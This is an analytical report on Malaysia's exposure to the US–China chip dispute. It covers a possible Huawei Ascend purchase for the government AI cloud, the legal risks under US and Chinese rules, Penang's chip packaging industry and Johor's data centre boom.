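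Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei the same day and gave no reason. A Huawei spokesman then said that the company had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none. This is hard to reconcile with Teo's speech, which mentioned eight chips. Skyvast may have borrowed them or got them from another company, or the speech may have been wrong. How Skyvast got the chips would make little difference under General Prohibition 10, which covers using and storing a chip as well as buying it.

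On 21 May the trade ministry, MITI, gave the government's fuller answer. It said that the project was not a government initiative (Kamil, 2025, *Full-Stack AI Infrastructure Not A Government Initiative, Says MITI*) and that Malaysia was committed to "all applicable export control laws" (Free Malaysia Today, 2025, *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry*). It also referred to multilateral principles, with the World Trade Organization at their core.

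By using the word "applicable", Malaysia reassured the United States without conceding that an American agency may regulate a sale between a Chinese and a Malaysian company. Beijing, which was calling the US measure unilateral bullying, would have welcomed the mention of multilateralism.

The timing suggests that American displeasure is the most likely explanation for the retreat, though no official said that the guidance caused it, and Teo's speech may just have gone further than the government had agreed. The retreat was also easy, because the government had no order to cancel and could leave the project to Skyvast. In 2026 the government could not distance itself as easily from its own cloud.

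### China's counter-warning

China's Commerce Ministry issued its threat on 21 May, the day of MITI's statement. A spokesperson said that anyone "implementing or assisting in the enforcement" of the US restrictions risked breaking Chinese law (Wang, 2025, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). The spokesperson named the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which China adopted in 2021.

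Article 12 of China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids any organisation or individual to carry out, or help to carry out, a foreign country's discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or organisations. A Chinese company that suffers harm can sue for compensation in a Chinese court. Rules that China issued in March 2025 also allow government departments to summon the offender and order it to change course. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* points out that neither the law nor the rules define what it means to "assist". If a company cancels a Huawei order, an outsider could struggle to tell whether it did so because of the US guidance or because its own project was late. Even a clause in a supplier's contract that requires compliance with the guidance might count as assisting.

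Geopolitechs found only one publicly known case under Article 12. A Chinese company had built a floating oil storage and water treatment module for a European firm. After the work was finished, the US Treasury imposed Russia-related sanctions on the builder, and the European firm refused to pay nearly 100 million yuan. The builder sued in China. The European firm eventually obtained a US Treasury licence and paid the bill.

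That case involved a finished job and an unpaid debt. A Malaysian ministry that compares two offers and picks Nvidia owes Huawei nothing, and it can cite speed, software or electricity costs as its reasons. But if TM signed a contract with Huawei, then cancelled it and blamed the US guidance in writing, Huawei would have a loss to claim and an admission to support it. Calling the decision purely commercial, as the government reportedly does, helps against such a claim but gives no protection under US law, where a buyer's reasons for wanting the chips don't matter.

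China became more willing to use such powers in 2026. On 2 May its Commerce Ministry forbade Chinese individuals and companies to comply with US sanctions on five refineries, the first such order under rules from 2021. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) explains that the order also binds the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, regardless of their head offices' instructions. On 15 May the Justice Ministry used a newer regulation, Order 835, against a European Union investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security equipment. That announcement applies to any organisation or individual.

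Debevoise thinks Order 835 arguably applies to people outside China, but finds it unclear what they would have to do in practice. Chinese companies can sue under it, and the law firm Cleary Gottlieb says China can also blacklist foreign organisations that take part in such measures. Neither of the May orders concerned Ascend chips. A similar order against the BIS guidance would raise the risk for Malaysian companies with business in China, and China first used Order 835 only a month after publishing it.

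### Who in Malaysia would bear the risk?

A government ministry faces the least risk in American courts. Foreign states have broad immunity in the United States, and prosecuting Malaysian officials over a computer purchase would be an extreme step against a country that has a trade agreement with Washington. The US government could more easily refuse the licences that Malaysia has needed for many advanced American chips since November 2026, and it could do so without proving that anyone violated General Prohibition 10.

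The risk China poses to Malaysia's government is mainly diplomatic. In November 2026 Malaysia told data centres to comply with US rules on AI chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). China would have a stronger complaint if Malaysia similarly told them to avoid Huawei's chips.

TM is more exposed because it is a listed company, and its state links might not protect it. In a 2023 case against Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, the US Supreme Court ruled that the main US law on sovereign immunity does not cover criminal prosecutions. Having a ministry buy the chips would not remove TM's exposure, because TM would still store and use them. TM could argue that its own government had ordered it to do so. Geopolitechs discusses a similar defence for Chinese companies and expects it to fail, since US judges tend to defer to the US government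 when it cites national security.

TM could have trouble with its suppliers long before a case reached court. Besides accelerators, the cloud would need storage, network equipment, software and maintenance, some of which would probably come from American companies. If BIS treats supplying a part or software update for an Ascend server as a violation, those companies have good reason not to supply TM, even if BIS's interpretation is legally doubtful. Lichtenbaum advises American firms to find out whether their customers use such chips and to ask them to confirm that they comply with US rules. TM would then have to explain its Huawei system to the same companies that support its Nvidia business. It could reduce the problem by buying a complete system from Huawei and keeping it separate, but it would then depend on Huawei for repairs and updates.

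A joint venture between Huawei and TM could itself face Entity List limits if a new BIS rule takes effect and Huawei's stake is large enough. The rule would extend the limits to affiliates of listed companies. It is on hold until 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

TM's legal risk in China is smaller as long as it has not signed. But a dispute over the AI chips could spread to the Huawei equipment in its existing network.

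General Prohibition 10 affects banks because it covers financing, and the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that this includes financing by people outside the United States. A loan to buy 910Cs would clearly be a problem, and a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the seller, might be too. A general-purpose loan to TM would be safer if the bank did not know the money was for Ascend chips. Since the project has public money, TM may not need to borrow for the chips, but a bank would still have to process the payment.

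Paying in dollars would add an obstacle, because dollar transfers usually pass through a bank in the United States, which could block or report the payment. Paying in ringgit or yuan would avoid that bank, but the US prohibition would still apply. A Malaysian bank with a branch in China also faces legal risk there. If it agreed to handle the payment and then refused because of the US guidance, Huawei could sue it in a Chinese court and seek to collect from the branch. A bank would therefore be safest declining before TM signs anything.

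## How does chip packaging tie Malaysia to both countries?

Malaysia packages chips that companies elsewhere have designed and usually made. American firms own many of the biggest packaging plants, a Chinese firm controls one that handles American processors, and both countries buy the output. The industry is worth far more to Malaysia than the Sovereign AI Cloud. Buying Huawei's accelerators would do the industry little direct harm, because the chips would arrive already packaged. The larger risk is that the US government would respond with measures that affect the packaging plants.

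### From wafer to working chip

A chip factory turns out wafers, thin discs of silicon that each carry up to thousands of identical circuits. Bare circuits are no use to a phone maker, because silicon is brittle, the contacts are tiny, and some of the circuits don't work. A packaging plant solves these problems in five steps:

1. Machines probe each circuit with fine needles to find the faulty ones, grind the wafer thinner, and saw it into separate dies.
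2. A machine picks up each good die and fixes it to a base, which is either a metal frame or a small, dense circuit board called a substrate.
3. The plant connects the die to the base. The older method uses wires thinner than a hair around the die's edge. In flip-chip packaging, the die has solder bumps across its whole face, and a machine turns it over and melts the bumps onto the substrate. This allows more connections, and shorter ones.
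4. The plant seals the die in resin or puts a metal lid on it to carry away heat.
5. Testers run the finished chip at different speeds and temperatures, reject the failures and sort the rest into grades.

Every chip must go through these steps before it can be sold, wherever the silicon came from. According to *Malaysian Semiconductor Industry* (2026), a report by Austria's trade promotion agency, Aussenwirtschaft Austria, interruptions at Malaysian plants during the pandemic delayed car and electronics production worldwide. Most of the work is still fairly conventional. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes Penang's speciality as high-volume, labour-intensive wiring, flip-chip assembly and final testing.

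### Why AI chips need advanced packaging

An AI accelerator needs data from memory very quickly, and memory chips elsewhere on a circuit board can't supply it fast enough. Designers therefore use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor. A typical recent stack has 1,024 data connections, each carrying about 8 billion bits a second, for a total of roughly 1 terabyte a second. Nvidia's Blackwell uses eight stacks to reach 8 terabytes a second.

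The processor needs more than 8,000 data connections to its memory alone, and the wiring on an ordinary substrate is too coarse to fit that many. In 2.5D packaging, the plant mounts the processor and memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with wiring almost as fine as a chip's own. In 3D packaging, it stacks dies on top of each other.

Advanced packaging also makes larger processors possible. Lithography machines can print a circuit of at most about 8.6 square centimetres at once, so a larger processor has to consist of several dies. Smaller dies waste less silicon, too. If a wafer has on average one fatal defect per 10 square centimetres, about 45% of 8-square-centimetre dies will work, compared with 67% of dies half that size. The packager can test the small dies and join only the ones that work, but a mistake in joining them can ruin every die and memory stack in the unit.

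Huawei's 910C, with two dies and eight memory stacks, depends on these techniques as much as Nvidia's chips do. TSMC does most of this work for Nvidia in Taiwan, and Huawei uses suppliers in China, so neither company relies on Malaysia for it. Malaysia contributes to the AI boom mostly through the other chips a data centre needs, such as ordinary processors, power controllers and network chips.

Claims about "advanced packaging" in Malaysia need some care because the term is broad. It covers about 46% of the world packaging and testing market, according to *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), a study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the main American chip industry group. Products that combine several dies with great precision are only a small part of that, and few companies can assemble them.

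### How big is the industry?

Politicians and journalists usually say that Malaysia has 13% of the world's chip packaging and testing. Economy Minister Akmal Nasrullah Mohd Nasir used the figure in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *E&E sector continues to drive Malaysia's exports, official says* (2026), and newspapers were already using it in 2024. Sources seem to disagree on what it measures. The minister applied it to "activities", CEPA to the market, and Aussenwirtschaft Austria to the capacity of contractors that package chips for other companies.

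BCG and SIA offer a better-defined estimate, putting Malaysia's share of capacity between 7% and 9% across 2022 and their forecast for 2032. Their range is more useful for Malaysia because it counts chipmakers' own plants as well as contractors, and companies such as Intel package their own chips there. The estimate is not new, though, and the recent boom may have changed the share. The minister also claimed that Malaysia is the world's sixth-largest chip exporter, a ranking that Aussenwirtschaft Austria dates to 2021.

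Malaysia exported 125.6 billion ringgit (about $30.5 billion) of electrical and electronic products in October 2026, 52.5% of all its exports and 87% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysia Sets Record RM41.8 Billion Trade Surplus Amid U.S. Chip Risks* (2026). The Sovereign AI Cloud's whole budget equals about half a day of those exports.

These are provisional customs values, and they overstate what Malaysia earns. They cover computers and telecoms equipment as well as chips, and they include a product's full price even if most of its value came from a wafer made in Taiwan. In October Malaysia also imported 94.8 billion ringgit of intermediate goods, the parts and materials that factories use. Aussenwirtschaft Austria estimates that electronics contributes 5% to 7% of GDP. The Star's *Time for Malaysia to keep its edge in global chips* (2024) put semiconductors alone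 at 25%, probably by dividing the industry's sales by GDP, which measures only value added.

The United States is a major buyer of Malaysian semiconductors. According to The Star's *E&E exports to US rise to RM325bil for last year* (2025), Malaysia sold it goods worth 198.9 billion ringgit in 2024. Electronics made up 60.4% of those exports, and semiconductors made up 46.8% of the electronics, which works out to about 56 billion ringgit. Bernama's *Malaysia Surpasses RM3 Trillion Trade Milestone in 2025* reported that total exports to the US rose to 233 billion ringgit in 2025. If semiconductors kept the same share, they came to about 66 billion.

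Sales to China are harder to measure. China is Malaysia's largest trading partner, but *The Highest Ever Value for Trade, Exports and Imports*, a release from Malaysia's export promotion agency, MATRADE, reported that exports to China grew more slowly in 2025 than exports to the US, Taiwan and Europe. Even a total for chips alone would be a poor measure of dependence on China, because customs records show where goods go next, not who finally uses them. An American company's chip may go from Penang to a Chinese factory and end up in a laptop in Ohio, while a chip sent to Taiwan may end up in a Chinese car.

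The number of jobs at risk is even vaguer. On 6 December 2026, Anwar said the US chip restrictions could affect "tens of thousands of workers", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). He gave this warning just after asking two ministers to find out from chipmakers what the impact would be.

### Who owns the plants?

Most of the industry is in Penang, a state in the north-west, and at Kulim, an industrial park just over the border in Kedah. Intel opened its first assembly plant outside the United States in Penang in 1972. It now has a $7 billion expansion there, including what Aussenwirtschaft Austria calls its first advanced packaging plant abroad, with about 4,000 skilled jobs planned. Intel originally planned to start production by the end of 2024, but Envisioning's *Semiconductor Assembly, Testing & Packaging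 Hub*, a technology-tracking page, later described the plant as 99% complete, with a launch due in 2026. Other American companies in Malaysia include Texas Instruments, Micron and the contractor Amkor.

European companies do more than packaging. Germany's Infineon is spending €5 billion on a factory in Kulim that makes power chips from silicon carbide, a material that handles high voltages well. Austria's AT&S has a €1 billion substrate plant there. ASE, a Taiwanese contractor, opened its fifth Penang plant in February 2025 as part of a plan to more than triple its floor space in Malaysia to 3.4 million square feet.

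Malaysian-owned contractors include Carsem and Inari Amertron, which packages radio chips for phones. Unisem is also a Malaysian contractor, based in Ipoh, south of Penang, but its largest shareholder is Tianshui Huatian, a Chinese packaging company.

The TF AMD plant in Penang best shows Malaysia's position. It packages processors for AMD, an American chip designer and one of Nvidia's main competitors, but is under Chinese control. In 2016 AMD sold 85% of the plant to TongFu Microelectronics, a Chinese contractor, keeping the other 15% and remaining the main customer. TF AMD has since announced a 1.5 billion ringgit expansion.

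That arrangement is legal, but it depends on how the US government treats TongFu. If BIS put TongFu on the Entity List and the suspended rule on affiliates came into force, the list's restrictions would also apply to the Penang plant, because TongFu owns more than half of it. AMD would then have to move the work or seek licences. Malaysia could be harmed in this way even if it bought nothing from Huawei.

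### One processor's route through Penang

The production of an AMD server processor shows where each government has influence. AMD's engineers design it with American software. TSMC makes the dies in Taiwan, partly on American machines. TF AMD joins several dies on a substrate, which might come from AT&S in Kulim, and tests the result. A server maker in Taiwan, Mexico or China buys the processor and builds it into a machine for a bank or a cloud company.

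American law applies to the chip wherever it goes, because the chip has an American design and is made with American tools, but the law rarely stops a sale. An ordinary server processor scores far below the threshold of 4,800 that BIS uses for AI chips, so AMD can sell it to most Chinese customers without a licence. AMD would need a licence to sell it to a buyer on the Entity List, or to sell a powerful accelerator to any buyer in China.

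Packaging companies sometimes also have to help identify the chip. After dies made by TSMC turned up in Huawei's accelerators, BIS issued a rule in January 2025 that presumed certain advanced chips were restricted unless a trusted company showed otherwise. An approved packager could do so by confirming that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Well-known designers such as AMD had their own approval, so the rule mattered more for small or unfamiliar designers.

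Some of those unfamiliar designers are Chinese. In December 2023 Reuters reported that Chinese companies were asking Malaysian contractors to assemble some of their high-end chips, including graphics processors, in case US sanctions on China widened. The contractors gain business but have to check more carefully what they are packaging and for whom.

The Penang packaging lines also depend partly on Chinese demand, because Chinese server and electronics makers buy American processors packaged there. Beijing can reduce those purchases without any dispute with Malaysia, for example by telling government offices to buy Chinese processors, as it began to do in 2023.

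### Moving into design and manufacture

Packaging is essential but earns little. According to Aussenwirtschaft Austria, contract packaging and testing accounts for about 6% of the value added in the world chip industry, while companies that design chips, including those that also make them, account for 57%. Malaysia's National Semiconductor Strategy, which Anwar launched in May 2024, aims to bring in more chip design work while keeping the packaging work.

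The strategy seeks 500 billion ringgit of investment in chip design, advanced packaging, equipment and at least one new wafer factory. The government promised to provide at least 25 billion ringgit of support and to train 60,000 engineers. It also wants to double Malaysia's share of world chip trade from 7% to 14% by 2029.

The investment target of 500 billion ringgit looks ambitious. Malaysia approved 85.4 billion ringgit of investment in electronics manufacturing in 2023 and 55.8 billion in 2024. At the 2024 rate, it would take about nine years to reach the target, even if all the money went to semiconductors. Approved electronics projects are more likely than most to go ahead, and over 90% of those approved in 2021 and 2022 have done so.

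Malaysia's main effort in chip design is an agreement with Arm, the British company whose processor designs are in nearly every smartphone. In March 2025 Malaysia agreed to pay Arm $250 million over ten years for access to its designs and for training, with a goal of 10,000 engineers. Local companies could then add their own features to a proven processor instead of designing one from scratch. But Malaysia would still depend on a foreign supplier for the core of its chips, and US controls could apply to those chips because Arm does some of its design work in the United States.

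By 2026 the programme had produced a design centre in Selangor, the state around Kuala Lumpur, with Arm, the Taiwanese company Phison and the Malaysian designer SkyeChip. SkyeChip had unveiled an AI processor, the MARS1000, in August 2025, too soon after the Arm agreement to be a result of it. The processor is for devices such as robots, not data centres. In February 2026 the economy minister still called the move beyond packaging an "ultimate test", according to SEMI (2026), the chip equipment makers' association.

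Manufacturing will probably take longer. Malaysia has a few wafer factories, but they make power chips, sensors and other specialised products, not advanced processors. A Chinese investment fund has owned 40% of one of them, SilTerra in Kulim, since 2021. SEMI expects 64 new wafer factories to open across Asia by 2029, only six of them in South-East Asia.

Advanced packaging is the more realistic next step, because it builds on skills that Penang already has. Malaysian companies including SkyeChip and Inari have formed a consortium to develop it. The consortium plans test production in 2026, solder bumping for flip-chip packages by 2027 and 2.5D packaging by 2028, according to Business Today's *Advanced Packaging, Malaysia's Next Semiconductor Battleground* (2026). If it succeeds, Malaysian-owned companies could assemble AI accelerators, but they would face export controls that barely affect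 the simpler chips they package now.

### What did Anwar reject on 1 December?

Anwar told parliament on 1 December 2026 that the United States required chips produced in Malaysia through American investment to go only to the United States, "subject to the existing agreements". He said Malaysia would accept this condition for US companies but would not extend it to other countries' companies: "We will not agree to conditions that go beyond this threshold" (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026).

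He said that if the American position meant companies from China or elsewhere could not invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets, "we do not agree with that". If China wanted its companies to send their Malaysian-made chips home, he considered that a matter for the companies.

Anwar named the United States as the source of the export condition, but he raised a ban on Chinese factories only as a possibility and attributed it to nobody. Headlines such as The Star's *Malaysia rejects any conditions restricting chip investments from other countries* (2026) can give the impression that someone had demanded one. The US rule of November, as The Straits Times describes it, restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that Chinese companies use, and requires licences for such chips in Malaysia and four other countries. It does not cover who may build a chip factory in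 Penang. American negotiators may have raised the idea of a ban in private, since Anwar had discussed the subject with Trump in Manila and with two senior US officials, but it is at least as likely that he was setting a limit before anyone asked.

The condition Anwar accepted is puzzling too. In October Malaysia exported 125.6 billion ringgit of electronics, but its exports of all goods to the United States came to only 38.3 billion, so at least 69% of the electronics went elsewhere. Not all of those came from American companies, but Intel and Texas Instruments sell worldwide, and a rule that sent everything they package in Malaysia to the United States would disrupt their business. Anwar was probably describing a narrower restriction loosely.

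On the day of the speech, Malaysia was still seeking clarification from Washington before putting the controls into effect, according to *US chip curbs*, a report for the broadcaster CNA (Ariffin, 2026). Five days later, Anwar described the restrictions differently, as limits on American chipmakers dealing with China, and said that negotiations continued. He also hoped that South-East Asian countries would take a common position, and had begun talks with Singapore.

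The refusal was consistent with what he had said before. In late November he said that Malaysia would keep working with Chinese companies while it watched American companies' chip exports to China, according to The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia's China ties* (2026). He also wanted foreign investors to pay for help in protecting their supply chains: "You pay. We are getting smart as a business." Malaysia can give up some of American companies' sales to China more easily than it can turn away Chinese investors, who own or part-own several of its plants.

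### Would a Huawei order endanger the factories?

A purchase of finished Ascend chips would not pass through Penang. General Prohibition 10 applies to people who deal in the suspect chips, so Intel does not break it by packaging its own processors in a country whose government has bought from Huawei. BIS officials read the rule broadly, so a Malaysian supplier could get into trouble if it knowingly sold parts for the Ascend servers, but that would affect a few companies at most.

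An offer from Huawei to package or assemble some of its accelerators in Malaysia would appeal to a government that wants these skills. But the Malaysian contractor would then be handling chips that BIS presumes to be illegal. American companies could stop sending it work, and suppliers of test machines and software could stop serving it. Importing complete machines from Huawei would be much safer for the packaging industry.

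The US government could retaliate more widely, through tariffs on semiconductors, slower licences or pressure on American companies to invest elsewhere. But it has a strong reason to spare the packaging plants, because American companies own many of them. BCG and SIA found that 97% of the world's chip packaging and testing takes place outside the United States, so American companies could not quickly bring the work home. A tariff or ban aimed at Penang would raise costs for Intel and its customers before it led Malaysia to reconsider a cloud contract.

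That protection is likely to weaken as other countries build capacity. BCG and SIA list four packaging projects in the United States: $2 billion from Amkor in Arizona, $3.5 billion from Intel in New Mexico, about $4 billion from South Korea's SK Hynix in Indiana, and a plant that Samsung was planning in Texas. They also expect Vietnam's share of world capacity to rise from less than 1% to 9% by 2032. A company with a working plant in Penang would not leave because of a 2 billion ringgit purchase of Huawei equipment. But a company choosing between Penang and Vietnam for its next plant might see the purchase as a sign of trouble with Washington and choose Vietnam, a loss that would not appear in Malaysia's statistics.

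## Who supplies and who rents Johor's data centres?

American companies, above all Nvidia, supply most of the AI chips in Johor's data centres. The customers are harder to identify, but people in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. The business therefore needs both American permission and Chinese demand, neither of which Malaysia controls. The Sovereign AI Cloud would use about 1% of Malaysia's operating capacity at the 12 to 17 megawatts estimated earlier.

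### Why the data centres went to Johor

Johor faces Singapore across a narrow strait. Singapore is the region's main hub for finance and undersea internet cables, and for years companies put their data centres there. But Singapore has little spare land or electricity, and its government paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022. Developers moved to Johor, the nearest place with room. *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, puts Johor's gain from the pause at $35 billion.

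Johor benefits from being close to Singapore. A signal crosses 50 kilometres of optical fibre in about a quarter of a millisecond, so a Singapore bank's customers would not notice that its computers were in Johor. Sites there can also reach the undersea cables by land. Distance matters less for training an AI model, since no user is waiting for an answer, but training needs a lot of power in one place. Johor had cheap land, affordable electricity and big plots. The area around Kuala Lumpur has more data centres, but 53% of those planned in Johor are designed for 100 megawatts or more, according to StarProperty's *Data centres at the core of Johor's digital economy push*.

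Politics also helped Johor attract data centres. Vichyanond (2026) argues in *Data Center Boom in Malaysia*, a study for the regional economic monitor AMRO, that the technological split between the United States and China made Malaysia attractive as neutral ground. Johor and Singapore also agreed on a joint special economic zone in January 2025. The cost advantage has shrunk a little, because new electricity tariffs in July 2025 could raise data centres' bills by 10% to 14%.

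### How big is the boom?

In 2021 Malaysia approved 1.25 billion ringgit of investment in data centres, 0.4% of all approved investment. In the first half of 2026 it approved 95.8 billion, or 43.9% of the total, according to Teoh (2026) in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. By the end of September, approved investment in data centres and cloud computing had reached 123.5 billion ringgit across 86 projects, 35.2% of the total, according to Mustaffa (2026) in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. These figures are for the whole country.

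The third quarter therefore added 27.7 billion ringgit, compared with an average of about 48 billion in the two quarters before it. Approvals had slowed before the US chip restrictions of November. But a few very large projects can swing a quarter's total, so the slowdown may not have been the start of a decline.

Most of the approved money is still unspent. In December MITI told parliament that Malaysia had approved 60 data centre projects on the peninsula, worth 368.39 billion ringgit, between the creation of a government task force in 2025 and 1 November 2026. According to Astro Awani's *Projek pusat data di Semenanjung catat pelaburan diluluskan RM368.39 bilion*, only four were operating, while 13 were under construction and 43 were still being planned.

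Even the number of approved projects is uncertain. In mid-October the Digital Ministry counted only 27, worth 225.97 billion ringgit, since the same task force began, according to The Star's *27 data centre projects worth RM225.97bil approved under task force* (2026). Malaysia is unlikely to have approved 33 more in two weeks. The ministries were probably counting different stages of approval, or one was using older data.

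Projects, working sites and electricity are three separate measures, and news reports often mix them up, along with national and Johor figures.

| Measure | Area | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre projects, November 2026 | Malaysia | 117 |
| Data centre projects, May 2026 | Johor | 65 |
| Projects in operation, May 2026 | Johor | 20 |
| Working capacity, 2026 | Malaysia | about 1,400 megawatts |
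| Working capacity, 2026 | Johor | 1,110 megawatts |
| Capacity if all current plans go ahead | Johor | 7,000 megawatts |
| Eventual maximum demand of the 117 projects | Malaysia | 23,500 megawatts |

The trade minister, Johari Ghani, gave the figures of 117 and 23,500 in November, and Mustaffa's article describes the 117 as data centres that Malaysia "has". The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026) reports that the government expects the entire country to need 22,500 megawatts in 2027, so many of the 117 must be only planned.

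The government expects far less than 23,500 megawatts by 2030. By August data centres had approval for 12,300 megawatts of electricity supply, and the energy minister, Fadillah Yusof, projected that their maximum demand would reach 8,390 megawatts by 2030, according to The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026). One reason for the gap, a former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa, is that operators may lock in the price by reserving far more electricity than they need, because the possible profit is larger than the penalty for not using it.

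A state official told the Johor assembly in May that 20 data-centre projects were operating, eight were being implemented and 37 were at earlier stages, as EconoTimes reported in *Johor Homeowner Raises Resale Concern Over Nearby Data-Center Work* (2026). The 20 operating projects used about 920 megawatts in March. The tracking site Baxtel lists 31 operating facilities in the state. The official count is probably lower because it counts plots of land, and one plot can hold several buildings.

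Johor had 10 megawatts of working data centre capacity in 2021, according to figures from the property consultancy Knight Frank in Mustaffa's *Johor’s data centre boom brings pylons, noise and property worries* (2026). It now has 1,110 megawatts, nearly four-fifths of Malaysia's total. Its chief minister put the share at 78.6% in August 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Johor leads data centre investment, projects worth RM164bil approved for Q2* (2025).

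### Landlords, chip operators, clouds and customers

A data centre can involve four kinds of company. The landlord puts up the building, secures electricity and cooling, and rents out space, usually priced by the megawatt. Johor's landlords include Bridge Data Centres (backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital), AirTrunk from Australia, Princeton Digital Group from Singapore, NTT from Japan, and GDS and ZDATA from China. The best-known Malaysian landlord is YTL, a conglomerate with a campus at Kulai.

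A chip operator buys the accelerators, installs them in its own building or a rented hall, and keeps them running. YTL is also a chip operator, as one of Nvidia's cloud partners. Speedmatrix, the Malaysian arm of the Singapore company Megaspeed, rented space from landlords until November, when the US put Megaspeed on the Entity List as a result of a chip-smuggling investigation.

Cloud providers sell computing by the hour, along with the software to use it. Microsoft has announced large sites in Johor, where Amazon and the Chinese companies Tencent and Alibaba have also invested. Oracle is also investing in Malaysia, and Google plans to spend $15 billion there, but these are national commitments and the money may not go to Johor. The biggest providers often own the building and the chips too, so they fill three of the four roles.

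The final customer uses the chips to train a model or run a service. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is the most prominent such customer in Malaysia. In June 2024, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then trade minister, said ByteDance planned to spend about 10 billion ringgit on an AI hub in Malaysia and another 1.5 billion on expanding its data centres in Johor.

Because so many companies are involved, it is hard to tell from a data centre's ownership who benefits from its chips. A Chinese AI developer could buy computing time from a cloud company in Singapore, which rents chips from a Malaysian operator that leases space in an American-backed building. The landlord might know the name of the operator but not of the cloud company or the developer.

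TM is also a landlord in Johor. Its joint venture with Nxera, a unit of Singapore's Singtel, has a 64-megawatt campus at Iskandar Puteri that could grow to 200 megawatts. That is several times the likely size of the government cloud. Tenants there will probably want American chips, and cloud companies that depend on US licences might avoid a landlord in trouble with BIS. TM therefore has both this business and its existing Nvidia service to protect when Malaysia decides on Huawei.

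### Why Chinese companies rent there

Malaysia publishes no inventory of the chips in its data centres, but strong evidence indicates that most of the accelerators are American. The big American clouds use Nvidia's chips or their own, and Huawei denied in 2025 that it had sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. An investment banker told Teoh that without GPU imports "you can't even offer any compute", which suggests that Chinese chips are not a ready substitute.

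Chinese companies rent in Malaysia largely because they can't buy the same chips at home. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In 2023 it extended the licence requirement to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries, so a Chinese firm could not ship Nvidia's best chips to its own building in Johor without a licence. But until November 2026 the rules mainly covered who received a chip and placed few restrictions on remote access. A Malaysian or Singaporean company could legally buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese developer whose engineers worked from Beijing or Hangzhou.

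Some of the demand comes from Chinese companies that run social media and online shopping services for millions of South-East Asians. These services work better on computers close to their users, and much of the work needs standard servers and storage, not the best accelerators.

Teoh cites unnamed people in the industry for the estimate that about half of capacity serves the Chinese market. Half of 1,400 megawatts is 700, enough to power about 350,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at 2 kilowatts each. The real number of accelerators must be well below that, because the 700 megawatts also powers ordinary servers. It is unclear whether "the Chinese market" includes a Chinese app's users in Indonesia. The Chinese share of AI computing could be higher or lower than half.

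The government can't easily check the estimate. Malaysian rules do not require data centres to disclose their end users, Teoh reported, and importing an AI chip requires no licence. Since July 2025, exporting American AI chips from Malaysia has required a permit, a rule aimed at smuggling. It does not apply to chips that stay in Johor, even if customers in China use them remotely.

Malaysia probably made itself easier to invest in by not asking about end users. But as a result, Nvidia and American investigators may know more about some customers of Johor's data centres than the Malaysian ministry that is accountable for them.

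Nvidia also requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. If the cap applied to chips, a partner with 10,000 accelerators could rent up to 4,900 of them to Chinese customers. The cap could instead apply to revenue or computing time, and the result might be quite different.

The cap is a supplier's contract term, so breaking it would not by itself violate US law. It does not apply to landlords that are not cloud partners, so they can fill a whole building with Chinese tenants. It works only if partners know who their customers are, which is difficult when a customer resells its computing time. A Chinese share of about half nationally is consistent with partners operating close to the cap, but it doesn't show that they comply with it.

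If the supply of American chips stopped, Huawei's Ascend chips could not replace what Johor sells to most of its foreign AI customers. Chinese companies can buy Ascend chips in China, subject to the shortage there, and have little reason to rent them in Malaysia at extra cost. American cloud companies would be very unlikely to use them. An Ascend system could still serve Malaysian ministries.

### What Malaysia earns

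The clearest benefit so far has been in construction. Malaysia's statistics department (DOSM, 2026) called data centres the main driver of Johor's economic growth in 2025, when the state's construction sector grew by 26.7%. Malaysia's services sector grew by 5.9% in the second quarter of 2026, and the law firm Pinsent Masons attributes part of this to demand from data centres.

MIDA projected that data centres would contribute 14.1 billion ringgit to the economy in 2025, according to TechNode Global. That is less than 1% of Malaysia's GDP and far below the investment MIDA approves. A large part of the spending leaves the country immediately because the chips come from abroad. A 100-megawatt site could hold about 50,000 Blackwell chips, which would cost $2.5 billion at the earlier assumption of $50,000 each. The building and its equipment might cost about $1 billion, so Malaysian builders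 and suppliers would be competing for less than a third of the total.

Data centres create few permanent jobs. MITI's rule of thumb is one or two permanent staff per megawatt, so a 200-megawatt data centre employs 200 to 400 people directly. Building it takes 1,600 to 2,400 workers at a time for 18 months to three years. MITI also told parliament that the industry had created 8,435 jobs by November. Since 1,400 megawatts would need at most about 2,800 permanent staff, most of the 8,435 jobs are probably in construction or away from the sites.

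Data centres create far fewer jobs than other industries for the same investment. In August 2025 Johor expected just over 6,000 jobs from 42 projects worth 164.45 billion ringgit, or about 27 million ringgit per job. Across all sectors, Malaysia approved 350.4 billion ringgit of investment in the first nine months of 2026 and expected it to create 152,090 jobs, or about 2.3 million ringgit per job, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia's approved investments rise 20.7 pct in first 9 months of 2026* (2026). Selangor expected about 2,400 jobs from the 39 data centres it approved between 2021 and 2025, according to The Star's *Almost 40 data centres approved in Selangor* (2026).

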